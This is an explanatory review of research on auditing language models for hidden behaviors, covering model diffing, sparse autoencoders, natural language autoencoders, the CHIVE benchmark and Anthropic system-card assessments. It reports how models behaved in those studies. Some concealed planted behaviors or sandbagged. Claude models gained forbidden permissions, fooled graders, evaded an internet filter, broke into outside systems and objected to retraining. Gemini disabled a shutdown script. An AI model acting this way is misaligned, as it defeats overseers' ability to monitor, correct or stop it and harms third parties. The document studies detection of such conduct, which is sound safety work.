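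Kocher and colleagues also applied Diff Mining to an open copy of the model from the 2025 auditing game. The top tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and several forms of "AI", and the list included tokens related to at least a third of the model's 52 planted biases. With Spanish and multilingual texts, the method found words for colors, which match a planted bias toward color words in Spanish answers.

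These tokens would give an auditor a head start, but they are only clues. For example, one bias concerns semicolons in JavaScript, and an auditor couldn't infer the semicolons from the token "JavaScript" alone. The researchers also had the full list of biases when they matched the tokens, so the result doesn't show how many biases an auditor would have identified without it.

**Comparing weights.** *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested a white-box method and a black-box method on AuditBench. The white-box method, SVD rank truncation, looks for the main direction of change in the model's weights. It subtracts each original weight matrix from its fine-tuned version and breaks the difference into simple parts with singular value decomposition:

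ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part reads one direction in its input (v) and writes one direction in its output (u), with strength σ. The method adds only the first and strongest part back to the original model, then questions the resulting model.

This works best if the first part contains most of the change. A common measure of this is the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared strengths divided by the square of the largest. If the strengths are 5, 2 and 1, the stable rank is 30/25, or 1.2, and the first part accounts for 83% of the squared change. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* reports values mostly between 1 and 2 for AuditBench models. It suggests that the first part holds the planted behavior and the weaker parts hold the effect of training the model not to confess, though nobody has confirmed this. If so, discarding the weaker parts would restore the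 model's tendency to confess.

This method counts as automated discovery because the algorithm finds the direction without anyone naming a behavior, and it doesn't need an SAE. It succeeded on 85% to 98% of attempts with document-trained models but only 18% to 38% with transcript-trained ones. The method seems to undo the concealment, which helps only if the model can describe its behavior. The lower rate fits this explanation, since transcript-trained models seldom confessed even before they learned not to.

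These rates aren't directly comparable with AuditBench's own. A stronger model, GPT-5, made the guesses, but it saw only the answers to 15 fixed prompts and could not ask further questions. The method also needs the original model, while continuing raw text with a helper had reached 83% to 87% on document-trained models without the original model.

The black-box method in the ICML paper, adversarial decoding, exaggerates the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' logits as the fine-tuned model writes. Suppose one token has a logit of 5 in both models, and fine-tuning has raised another token's logit from 1 to 3. Normally the first token would be more likely. Adding 1.5 times the difference raises the second token's logit to 6, which makes it more likely than the first. This method matched SVD rank truncation, so searching the model's internals again achieved no more than comparing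 outputs. Adversarial decoding also worked without the original model, using a model with a prompt about safety as the reference.

**Describing changes in words.** Other researchers have trained models to describe how a fine-tuned model differs from the original. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) trained an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed. The training used many artificial examples of fine-tuning with known effects. In a first test, models with this add-on could report hidden behaviors. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used a tool that turns activations into text. Each test model had a secret word, and for most of them, that word appeared in the description of how their activations differed from the original model's.

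Some words, such as "book" and "song", appeared in the descriptions regardless of the fine-tuning, so an auditor has to compare each description with those of other fine-tuned models before drawing conclusions. A secret word is also easier to uncover than a tendency, because a single correct word reveals it.

### How closely planted behaviors resemble real ones

Most of these test models learned one behavior from a large amount of narrow training data. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, which may make planted behaviors easier to find than ones that emerge gradually. When researchers mixed unrelated text into the fine-tuning data to imitate how developers normally train a model on many subjects at once, the activation-based method that Kocher and colleagues used for comparison became less accurate.

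The success of SVD rank truncation can depend heavily on a model having a single planted behavior. The model from the 2025 auditing game has 52 biases, and its weight changes were spread over more directions. Keeping only the strongest part of those changes revealed none of the biases. Keeping two or three parts let the investigator identify three biases with its ten guesses, but it mentioned reward models only with three parts. An auditor of a real model would not know how many parts to keep.

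Test models can also fail to behave as their makers intended. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes agents that question two models to find differences between them. When the change was subtle, these agents did better than agents that examine only one model. When tested on a model trained to have a secret behavior, they found differences from the original model but missed the intended one. The researchers argue that the test model was at fault. They may be right, but auditors of a real model would have no known answer to settle whether the tool or the model was at fault.

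AuditBench contained a flaw that nobody had planted. In the first set of models trained with KTO, about 11% of the training pairs mistakenly rewarded the model for writing a user's message. Some models then continued their answers with an invented reply from the user. Sheshadri and colleagues discovered this by having a language model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for unexpected behavior, and found it in about a fifth of them. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. A black-box search had found a real, unknown problem, though one that was visible in the text.

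Black-box methods may work only when behaviors are this visible. The saboteurs in the audit by Treutlein and colleagues did not try to hide, and some of their reasoning mentioned a goal of sabotage. Kocher and colleagues describe a harder game, in which auditors had to identify which two of five models deliberately underperformed on certain tests. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly. Sheshadri and colleagues cite this game as a case where black-box access was not enough.

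In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built five test models that misbehaved only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. Ten black-box attacks, including chosen openings and requests to speak as another character, also failed to distinguish these models from harmless ones.

Their alternative is to train the model briefly on obvious examples of a suspected behavior, while changing only a random 3% to 25% of the trainable weights. A model that already has the tendency should pick it up more easily. The score is

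R = strength of the behavior after limited training / strength after training all the weights.

This distinguished the five models from their harmless counterparts. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models, all of which showed their planted behavior clearly, from the original model. The examples only had to be on a related subject. For the model that opposed AI regulation, for example, they dismissed safety checks and argued for rapid deployment.

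The method also worked on behavior nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes says it has run code when it hasn't, but a large prompt search had found no sign of it angrily attacking users or recommending hard drugs. With 5% of the weights trained, R was 0.64 for the false reports of running code and 0.00 for the other two behaviors. Kane and colleagues similarly detected a tendency to express distress in Google's Gemma 3 27B, which usually does so only after several exchanges.

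Because the method picks weights at random, it doesn't locate the cause of a behavior. It also requires examples of the behavior, so it can only test for behaviors someone already suspects. Kane and colleagues did not compare it with other auditing tools or measure how often it gives false alarms. Their results do show that access to the weights can reveal tendencies that ordinary questions miss, without any search for circuits or latents.

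CHIVE, a project from Anthropic's fellows program, tested interpretability tools on behaviors that no one had planted. Its agents look for unexpected behavior in language models, then edit the prompts to find out what causes it. Other agents then predicted the results of these edits, and those with tools for reading activations did no better than those with only the transcript. All the predicting agents already had an example of the behavior, so the test measured how well the tools help explain a behavior, not how well they help find one.

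## Safety assessments of Claude models and a test of the tools behind them

A company preparing to release a new model has to judge whether the model is safe, but it has no planted behavior to check its findings against. Since September 2025, Anthropic has examined the internals of several Claude models as part of that judgment. It publishes the results in system cards, its reports on how it tested each model.

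### Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests

Many safety tests put a model in an invented situation that tempts it to misbehave. In one, the model has leaked a company's secrets and gets a chance to delete the evidence unobserved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no harmful action in any of 100 such scenarios, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 took harmful action in about 11%. But in over 80% of the scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 remarked that the situation looked like a test.

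Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Sonnet 4.5 notes that models rarely misbehave after saying they might be in a test. Researchers could set aside the conversations where a model says this, but a model might recognize a test without mentioning it. To look for unspoken recognition, Anthropic ran what it believed was the first white-box audit of a leading model before release.

The researchers trained an SAE on a copy of the model saved during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They ranked latents by how much their average activity on test prompts had risen between an early copy and the finished model, much as OpenAI's researchers had done to explain emergent misalignment. They had not specified test recognition as the target, so this was automated discovery. On tests for misalignment, several latents for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose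 activity rose most. In the 100 scenarios, the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, so these latents could not have been responding to the model's own remarks.

The ranking still needed a lot of interpretation. For the 100 scenarios, the top ten also included latents for word fragments and for colons in a data format. The researchers took four latents as signs of test recognition, and people had replaced the automatic labels of all four.

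Two simpler sources of evidence supported the SAE finding. During training, the model had remarked on tests more and more often, which was plain from reading its answers. The researchers also exaggerated the difference between its logits and those of Sonnet 4, as in the adversarial decoding that later did well on AuditBench. This made the model remark on tests more often, and often earlier in its answer. The SAE helped direct the audit, because Anthropic chose test recognition as the main subject on the basis of both the remarks and the latents.

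The next step was to find out whether recognizing a test changed what the model did. The researchers subtracted one vector at a time from the model's activations while it worked through the scenarios. They had 14 vectors from three sources:

| Source | Vectors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents whose activity had risen during training | 4 | Fake or suspicious content; machine-generated text |
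| SAE latents found in other ways | 6 | Living in a simulation or dream; fantasy and fiction |
| Contrasting prompts | 4 | A fictional scenario minus a real one; testing minus conversation |

Subtracting any of the 14 vectors made the model remark on tests less often. Subtracting some of them also brought back harmful actions, at a rate of 8% to 9% for the most effective vector and 0% to 5% for most of the others. When the researchers subtracted ten random SAE latents at the same strength, the model took no harmful actions, so the increase wasn't just a result of disturbing the model.

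This result came only partly from the SAE. In the example Anthropic printed at length, where the model deletes the incriminating files, the vector came from contrasting prompts. In a separate set of automated audits, two vectors stood out for increasing several kinds of bad behavior. One was the SAE latent for fake or suspicious content, and the other came from the prompts about fictional and real scenarios. The researchers didn't match the strength of the two kinds of vector, so the results don't show which kind is more effective. But a developer could have reached the same main conclusion with a few pairs of sentences and no SAE.

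Anthropic concluded that recognizing tests explained part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over Sonnet 4. The rise from 0% to 8% or 9% would, taken literally, mean that it explained most of the improvement, but this was the largest effect among 14 vectors, and other tests gave smaller effects. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 always remarked on the test and never misbehaved. Subtracting the vectors raised its rate of harmful actions to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. In scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. Anthropic couldn't rule out that some vectors also carried a tendency to behave ethically, in which case subtracting them might have increased harmful actions by weakening that tendency.

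The latents detected misbehavior poorly. Among responses in which an earlier copy of the model did not mention a test, the latents separated harmful responses from harmless ones only slightly better than chance.

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, noting that even the steered model behaved no worse than Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1. Because of the finding, Anthropic called for more realistic tests and recommended white-box audits before every major release.

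### Monitoring the training of Claude Mythos Preview

By April 2026, Anthropic was also using SAE latents to monitor training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company gave only to selected partners because of its hacking skills, describes the procedure:

1. List concepts of concern, such as deception, and use contrasting prompts to find the SAE latents that match them.
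2. Take regular samples of transcripts from training. Flag a transcript if a latent's highest activity is in the top 1% for a reference set.
3. Have Claude sort the flagged transcripts into groups and drop the uninteresting ones, such as those in which the model is only writing fiction about deception.
4. Have people read the most worrying groups.

In one flagged transcript, a latent for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched a computer for its scoring criteria. In another, where a latent for guilt and shame was active, the model emptied files because a bug had left it without a tool for deleting them. Anthropic worried that rewarding such a workaround could teach the model to ignore restrictions more generally.

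Anthropic sometimes corrected problems in training that this system had revealed, which is the clearest case in its assessments of SAE latents affecting what the company did. But the researchers had named the concepts and written contrasting prompts for them, which is all a steering vector or a probe needs. The latents picked out these episodes from a very large number, but the actions were plain to see in the transcripts, so a language model that reads the transcripts would be another baseline. Anthropic did not compare the latents with a steering vector, a probe or a language model.

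The latents were less useful for explaining behavior. In one session, the model lacked the credentials it needed and tried to extract them from another program's memory. A latent for unsafe and risky code was active on and off throughout, and most active when the model proposed tools for reading that memory. Subtracting this latent led the model to do the task by ordinary means. Adding it also made the model search the memory less often, because it refused the task and described it as unsafe. In some other settings, a moderate boost made the bad action more likely and a strong boost made it less likely. So an active latent with an alarming label may be pushing the model either toward an action or away from it.

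Anthropic also wanted to know why training had made some reckless behaviors more common. It found no clear relationship between a latent's effect on behavior and the change in its activity during training, and the effects themselves often changed as training went on. In some cases, the researchers found the cause with a plain text search of the training data for key phrases or commands from the behavior. They found examples that had rewarded something very similar.

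### Natural language autoencoders

The same assessment relied on a newer tool, now part of what Anthropic calls a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a short passage of text. One language model, the activation verbalizer, describes the activation at a single token. A second model rebuilds the activation from the description alone, so descriptions that preserve more information score better. This training doesn't need labels, whereas an activation oracle is trained on questions with known answers.

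People can read an NLA's output without interpreting a dictionary of latents. But like an activation oracle, an NLA doesn't isolate the cause of a behavior, so it is an alternative to automated discovery rather than an example of it.

A verbalizer may also invent details in its descriptions, so Anthropic looks for concepts that recur, especially across several tokens. Recurrence shows that the activations contain a concept, but not that the model is acting on it.

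The verbalizer and the SAE sometimes supported different interpretations of the same event. In one case, a safety filter stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous setting into a script. The model agreed that the filter was right, but then wrote the script so that the user could add the setting later. SAE latents for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active, which suggests deliberate deception, but the verbalizer's output indicated that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic reconciled the two by supposing that the latents indicated that the model was getting around a check, not that it considered this wrong.

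Anthropic used the verbalizer to estimate how often Mythos Preview recognized a test without saying so, applying it just before each of the model's turns in automated audits. Scenarios that openly mentioned testing were left out. Anthropic found no sign of recognition in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and recognition in 7.6%, which the model mostly didn't mention. It found silent recognition in 0.3% of about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions at Anthropic. A vector computed from contrasting prompts gave noisy results that agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's.

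### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, are the same model with and without certain safeguards against misuse. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company monitored their training with probes for concepts it had chosen in advance. It ran the probes on every transcript during most of post-training and again corrected some of the problems they revealed. These top-down probes therefore replaced the SAE latents that Anthropic had used for this purpose with Mythos Preview.

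Probes could also find problems unrelated to their labels. For example, a boredom probe flagged a session in which the model copied a reference solution from a project's history and reported the result as its own work. An AI investigator then examined the flagged transcripts for differences between what the model wrote and what its activations contained, mainly using an NLA.

Several published cases from the two 2026 assessments show what these tools added:

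| What the model did | What the transcript showed | What the internal tools added |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview gained forbidden permissions with code that then erased itself | It called the method "sneaky" but explained the erasure as tidiness | Verbalizer: a cleanup to avoid detection. SAE: latents for concealment and manipulation |
| Mythos Preview used an answer it had seen by accident | It reasoned aloud that its result should not look implausibly precise | Both tools: avoiding suspicion |
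| Mythos Preview used macros despite a ban | It added a line of code claiming that it had not | Verbalizer: a trick to fool a grader |
| Mythos 5 tried to get around a ban on internet access | It split a web address into pieces and called this a connection check | NLA: a deliberate trick to pass the filter |
| Mythos 5 described an image that was missing | It gave a detailed description with no image in the prompt | NLA: the description is made up |
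| Mythos 5 stopped a thorough search after one step | It had 2.43 million tokens left | NLA: worry about running out of tokens |

A careful reader could have seen all of these actions without any internal tool. The tools added evidence about motive, in varying amounts. Mythos Preview's reasoning about the precision of its answer already revealed its motive, while nothing Mythos 5 wrote explained why it abandoned its search. None of the motives has been checked independently, and in the macros case Anthropic didn't test whether thoughts about a grader influenced the model.

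An NLA could easily mislead, as a staged conversation about retraining shows. Mythos 5 calmly refused to consent to retraining and wrote that it would not sabotage anything, but the NLA's descriptions at the same tokens included "weighing sabotage". Anthropic warned against taking that description as the model's real attitude, because the whole conversation was about the model's autonomy and its objections to retraining.

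The NLA was most useful for detecting signs that a model was thinking about its grader, which the model's text rarely revealed. In some coding tasks used for training, another model grades the work partly on how the coding model communicates. Anthropic examined 50 random tokens from each transcript with the NLA and had Claude judge whether the descriptions mentioned a grader. Signs of unspoken thoughts about grading were frequent in tasks where a model could exploit its grader, and they became more common during training. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning also detected an increase but flagged far fewer transcripts.

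Vectors from contrasting prompts supported the finding. Within the exploitable tasks, transcripts that the NLA had marked were more similar to the vectors for grading than unmarked ones were. Anthropic tried to measure the same thing with SAEs but could not, and suspected that either the SAEs had no suitable latents or its way of interpreting latents was inadequate. The SAE for Mythos Preview had also failed to find thoughts about a grader where the verbalizer found many, so automated discovery failed on the concept where an internal tool had its best result.

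When Anthropic subtracted the vectors for grading, the model hedged less about minor decisions and talked less about its own good conduct, and its training reward fell. Rewriting the tasks to look more like real use also reduced these habits, but it lowered the NLA's measure of grader awareness only modestly. Thoughts about a grader were therefore probably just one of several causes. The habits were mostly superficial, and Anthropic did not change training in direct response.

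The evidence on test recognition had become harder to interpret by then. Anthropic measured this recognition in Mythos 5 with two internal methods, an NLA and vectors from contrasting prompts, and by asking the model how likely it was that a conversation was artificial. All three methods could distinguish tests from real use, but the correlations between them were small. Their results differed most on tests built from real coding sessions, where the vectors gave scores close to those for real use, while the NLA and the model's own answers indicated much more recognition.

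The steering experiment also gave less clear results than it had for Sonnet 4.5. Of three vectors meant to capture test recognition, only one clearly reduced the model's remarks about tests while increasing misbehavior. Control vectors, made from pairs such as a train arriving and a train leaving, changed misbehavior by a similar or smaller amount. Anthropic cited work by Aranguri and Bloom suggesting that the vector contrasting testing with conversation may affect how friendly and conversational the model is, and some of the company's own experiments supported this. Steering with the same vector had made Sonnet 4.5 delete the files, so that example is weaker evidence about test recognition than it first appeared.

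### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real computer systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning transcripts.

The most serious case involved Mythos 5. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public source of most Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it kept insisting that everything was simulated. Anthropic used both black-box and internal methods to find out whether the model really believed this:

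| Method | Needs internal access? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Show each piece of evidence on its own to a fresh copy of the model | No | The copy judged 79% of it to be from real systems; in the incident, the model clearly did so for 1% of its actions |
| Add evidence that the system is real, just before the model commits to its plan | No | The model mentioned that the target might be real 88% of the time instead of 11%, but went ahead about as often |
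| Tell the model that its answer about possible harm is private | No | It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time instead of 13% |
| Look for unspoken words of doubt in the activations | Yes | Signs at 11.6% of tokens where the model called the situation simulated, compared with 8.2% in a control |
| Apply an NLA to the 234 actions that called the situation simulated | Yes | Signs that it was real in 44 of them (19%) |
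| Apply an NLA to 2,430 answers that denied any harm | Yes | Consistent signs of making excuses in 103 of them (4%) |

The search for words of doubt used the template lens, which compares an activation with the average activation just before a given word in ordinary text. The lens can therefore detect "perhaps" in the activations even when the model writes something else.

The black-box results are stronger because they compare the same model under different conditions. The 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often an NLA produces the same signal by mistake. Anthropic also offered an innocent explanation for the 4%. In these answers, the model argued that the situation was simulated, so NLA output about building a justification may only have been describing the text.

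A similar analysis of a second model had a better control. The NLA detected signs of excuses in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target but then continued its task. It detected no reliable sign in the control answers, where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. Anthropic still called the internal evidence only weakly suggestive, and said it trusted the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions most.

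Anthropic responded by adding tests with impossible tasks, expanding the training that teaches models to respect limits, isolating its test environments better and improving its monitoring. All of these measures would have made sense without the internal evidence. Anthropic's checks before release, which for Mythos 5 included the probes and NLAs, had not revealed the risk of misbehavior this serious.

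Simple methods also did well when Anthropic tested which monitors would have caught the incidents. One monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it read the model's reasoning, because the reasoning led it to treat the situation as unreal. When it saw only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. Classifiers for hacking requests, which include probes, flagged more than 40% of turns in each of the three main incidents from the actions alone. However, they respond to hacking in general, including the hacking that the exercises asked for.

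### CHIVE

Internal tools are most persuasive in these assessments when they seem to explain why a model did something. CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) tests whether they can explain this. The true cause of a model's behavior is usually unknown, so an explanation can't be checked directly. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether an explanation helps predict what happens when the prompt changes. Two of the researchers, Ong and Subhash Kantamneni, had also helped develop NLAs, so the test came partly from people who build these tools.

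CHIVE first collects behaviors and establishes what affects them:

1. Give a model a set of prompts and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Have a second model read the responses and pick out unexpected behavior.
3. Have an AI agent run 5 to 15 experiments on each behavior. In each, the agent edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how much the frequency of the behavior changes.
4. Have a separate model judge how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

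In one case, Google's Gemma model made a mistake in a function for generating random numbers. The agent attributed the mistake to misleading parameter names, which implies that renaming the parameters should prevent it. If the mistake appeared in 24 of 30 responses to the original prompt but only 3 of 30 after the renaming, the claim that renaming changes the behavior would be true. If it still appeared in 23 responses, the claim would be false. Karvonen and colleagues counted only these measured outcomes as right answers, not the agent's written explanations, because a language model wrote the explanations and many may be incomplete or partly wrong.

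The test uses another agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in most experiments. The agent receives the original transcript, a description of the behavior and one proposed edit, and it estimates the probability that the edit would change the behavior. Some versions could also examine the first model's activations up to five times with one of three tools: an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. The researchers chose these tools because each had helped in an earlier auditing game, although the SAE added little in AuditBench.

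No tool beat the transcript alone in tests with two target models and predictors from three model families. The result held when the researchers changed the tools' settings and tried, by hand and automatically, to get the predictor to use the tools better.

The agents made some use of the tools. In the random-number case, the NLA's output indicated that Gemma was probably generating an integer between "min" and "max", which helped the predictor identify the parameter names as the cause. In other cases, the tools missed the relevant information or misled the predictor, which canceled out the gains.

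Karvonen and colleagues found a more general reason in the tools' outputs, which almost never stated that the part of the prompt in question caused the behavior. The outputs nearly always described both, but the predictor could usually see both in the transcript already. A tool might report that the model is thinking about "min" and "max" and about random numbers, but the predictor had to use indirect clues, often spread over thousands of tokens of output, to guess what the model would write if the names were different.

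This limitation applies to SAE latents too, because an active latent may have little effect on the answer. The predictors could only read activations, so CHIVE did not test ablation, steering or attribution graphs, which are designed to trace causes.

A black-box use of the same data was more successful. The researchers trained two Qwen models to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change the models' own behavior. Both improved on new cases. They also got much better at predicting whether removing a hint from the prompt would change their answer, a task they had not been trained on. Training them to write full explanations of their behavior gave weaker, mixed results.

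### Reasons for keeping the tools

Anthropic still uses these tools in its system cards, and Karvonen and colleagues gave several reasons why their result doesn't rule out this use. In CHIVE, anyone who can run the model can find the right answer by trying the edit. Researchers preparing a system card mostly use internal tools when they have no such answer to check against. This explains why they want the tools, but it doesn't show that the tools are accurate in those cases, where errors are also harder to notice.

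Karvonen and colleagues also pointed out that most behaviors in CHIVE were simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. More sophisticated behavior, such as writing code to fool a grader, may be represented more clearly in the activations. Anthropic's experience gives this mixed support. NLAs found unspoken thoughts about graders, but SAEs failed on this concept, which Anthropic thought was probably because of its complexity. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged that failure on simple behaviors with checkable causes is not encouraging for harder ones.

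Their best argument is that system cards often examine what a model believed or noticed, while CHIVE tests what would change its behavior. Learning that a model recognized a test or knew it was hiding something can be valuable even if that knowledge didn't affect its actions, especially when a tool reveals the concept without anyone looking for it. The NLA's signs of grader awareness fit this description, since they were common where the written reasoning seldom showed any. Once researchers had a concept to write prompts about, the vectors from contrasting prompts gave a partly independent check.

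But as the researchers noted, claims about belief often imply a claim about causes. A model's belief that a workaround was legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it believed otherwise. Testing that requires changing the prompt or the activations, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos 5 clearer evidence that its targets were real. The model's written reasoning changed but its actions hardly did, so even an accurate reading of its stated view would have been a poor guide to its behavior.

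Karvonen and colleagues also criticized how system cards present these cases. Most cards don't report what an investigator would have concluded from the transcript alone, so readers generally can't tell how much the tool contributed. The researchers suggested separating what is visible in the transcript from what only the tool revealed. They also advised treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive until the tools do better on tests like CHIVE.

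## How AI labs changed their interpretability research after 2024

In 2024, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were all training SAEs on large language models, and many researchers hoped SAEs would eventually explain a network completely. By December 2026, DeepMind and Anthropic had both stopped treating full explanation as their main goal. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an outsider's account, describes a loss of confidence in 2024 and 2025. It reports that techniques that had worked on tiny models failed on real ones, teams that decomposed the same model got different results, and a latent labeled "God" might be active on any vaguely awe-inspiring text. The labs' own reasons are more specific and differ between labs.

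### Google DeepMind's turn to measurable tasks

DeepMind's team hoped that SAEs would turn any activation into a readable list of concepts, which would make most other interpretability work easier. For much of 2024, the team judged its SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of active latents. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) count this among the team's significant tactical errors. The scores improved, but nobody knew how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. The team felt it had learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could do what it wanted.

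The team learned much more from comparing SAEs with linear probes at detecting harmful requests, because this test could clearly show which method worked better. After SAEs did poorly on it and at removing knowledge from models, the team lowered the priority of SAE research in March 2025. Nanda and colleagues still consider SAEs powerful for discovery, but not useful enough to justify the amount of work the field was putting into them.

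On December 1, 2025, the team announced a broader change, which it calls pragmatic interpretability. Its purpose is to help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, go well. A typical project has four steps:

1. Choose a problem whose solution would help with that purpose, such as catching a model that secretly works against its developers.
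2. Turn the problem into a proxy task, which researchers can measure on today's models. A good proxy task is one where success would convince them that they had made progress on the real problem.
3. Try the simplest methods first, including prompting, steering, linear probes and reading the model's written reasoning. Develop a new method only if these fail.
4. Keep checking that the proxy task still tracks the problem. A lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions could score perfectly on a test and miss real deception.

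Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but the team suggests pausing after about two weeks to ask whether the findings help with any measurable task. It also holds work on GPT-2 small and on models with planted flaws to a higher standard, since the results may not carry over to leading models. Many of the circuit studies described earlier used those models.

The team tried simple methods first in its study of Gemini 2.5 Pro. While solving math problems in a computer terminal, the model received a message that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown, which could have been a sign of self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they added an instruction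 that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need the white-box methods they had planned to use if simpler ones failed.

Nanda and colleagues would still welcome a complex method that came from full reverse-engineering if it demonstrably worked on an important task. In their leading example of success, Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, SAE latents had no clear advantage over vectors computed from contrasting prompts.

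### Hendrycks and Ngo on what went wrong

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thought DeepMind had reached the right conclusion far too late. Commenting on the announcement, he wrote that he had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years and had therefore left it out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, his 2021 list of research priorities. He called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed the field's excessive admiration for a few leading researchers. He also linked to a more recent article that calls mechanistic interpretability a misguided quest.

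The results so far support part of his view, since years of work on SAEs have produced few safety gains that simpler methods could not match. They don't show that the program was misguided from the start, because a good idea that needs more time could also produce poor results in its first few years. In its announcement, DeepMind credited SAEs with real discoveries, such as a model's internal signs of whether it recognizes a person's name, and allowed that more ambitious goals might succeed with more time.

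Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to pragmatic interpretability from the opposite side. He doubted that scientists make important discoveries by asking which project will have the most impact, or which will produce useful results within ten years. He argued that discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity and that their uses are nearly impossible to foresee. Before they had thought of their theories, Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how those theories would change the world. Ngo believed that much of the AI safety field had settled for small improvements and no longer tried to understand intelligence. He saw pragmatic interpretability as a step in the same direction, though a more principled one than most.

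One reader replied that many researchers believe small improvements can substantially reduce the risk from AI, and that nearly all progress happens this way. Another pointed out that curiosity had also driven AI development and so helped create the danger. Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand cognition, while deep learning researchers made progress by setting that question aside and improving measurable scores.

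DeepMind's team had anticipated the objection in its announcement. The team conceded that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs, and said its members disagreed about how much to do. But it argued that researchers already do more of this work than its value justifies, because they enjoy it.

DeepMind's experience with SAEs can't settle this dispute. The team spent much of 2024 trying to improve a score rather than doing open-ended science, so Ngo could take the experience as a warning against optimizing for metrics. Nanda could conclude instead that the team chose the wrong metric.

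### OpenAI's sparse models and Leo Gao's defense

In November 2025, OpenAI's researchers took another approach and presented a language model designed to be interpretable. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to every neuron in the neighboring layers, so what the model learns is spread over a great many connections. In OpenAI's weight-sparse transformer, most connections have a weight of zero, so each neuron interacts with only a few others. The model is not capable enough to replace commercial ones. According to t3n's *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box*, Leo Gao of OpenAI estimated that it was at most as capable as GPT-1, the company's 2018 model, though nobody had compared them directly.

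In December 2025, Gao, who had also led OpenAI's work on an SAE with 16 million latents, responded to the shift toward pragmatic interpretability. His *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers should still aim to understand networks fully.

Gao's first reason is that different mechanisms can produce the same behavior. An honest model and one pretending to be honest may give identical answers. He compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, where each test provides little information and the overall picture can mislead. With a debugger, a programmer can see at once that several assumptions were wrong.

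The second is that future AI systems will probably differ greatly from current ones. If developers know why a safety method works, they can better judge whether it will keep working, or may at least see in advance that it will fail. He expects many pragmatic methods to break at some point, and says their users are hoping they last long enough.

Gao also disputes the claim that ambitious research lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with values predicted from their written explanations and measure how much worse the model performs. They can also remove everything outside a proposed circuit and test whether the model still shows the behavior. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, which leaves plenty of room to measure progress.

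Gao uses the circuit for the John-and-Mary task as a benchmark. The 2022 circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, and it left out the MLPs. In the sparse models, behaviors of roughly similar complexity need only about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favors the new method because its models were trained to be simple, as Gao acknowledges, while the 2022 circuit came from GPT-2 small, an ordinary model. He guesses that the techniques could be extended to existing models.

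One reader questioned whether full understanding is possible, because models absorb more of the world's detail than a person could hold in mind. Answering even a single question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model changes the answer. The reader had once hoped for good approximate explanations, but had become less optimistic because of backup components and the "negative" heads that ACDC tends to miss. The reader also asked how seeking approximate explanations differs from pragmatic interpretability, but still wanted some researchers to pursue the ambitious work, since it might produce new abilities and apply to very different AI systems.

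A second reader defended Gao by arguing that if developers keep changing a model until a detector stops raising alarms, they may end up with a model that still has the problem but no longer triggers the detector. Someone who understood the mechanism could correct the cause. The argument depends on having enough time, and this reader thought the ambitious program might need ten years, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

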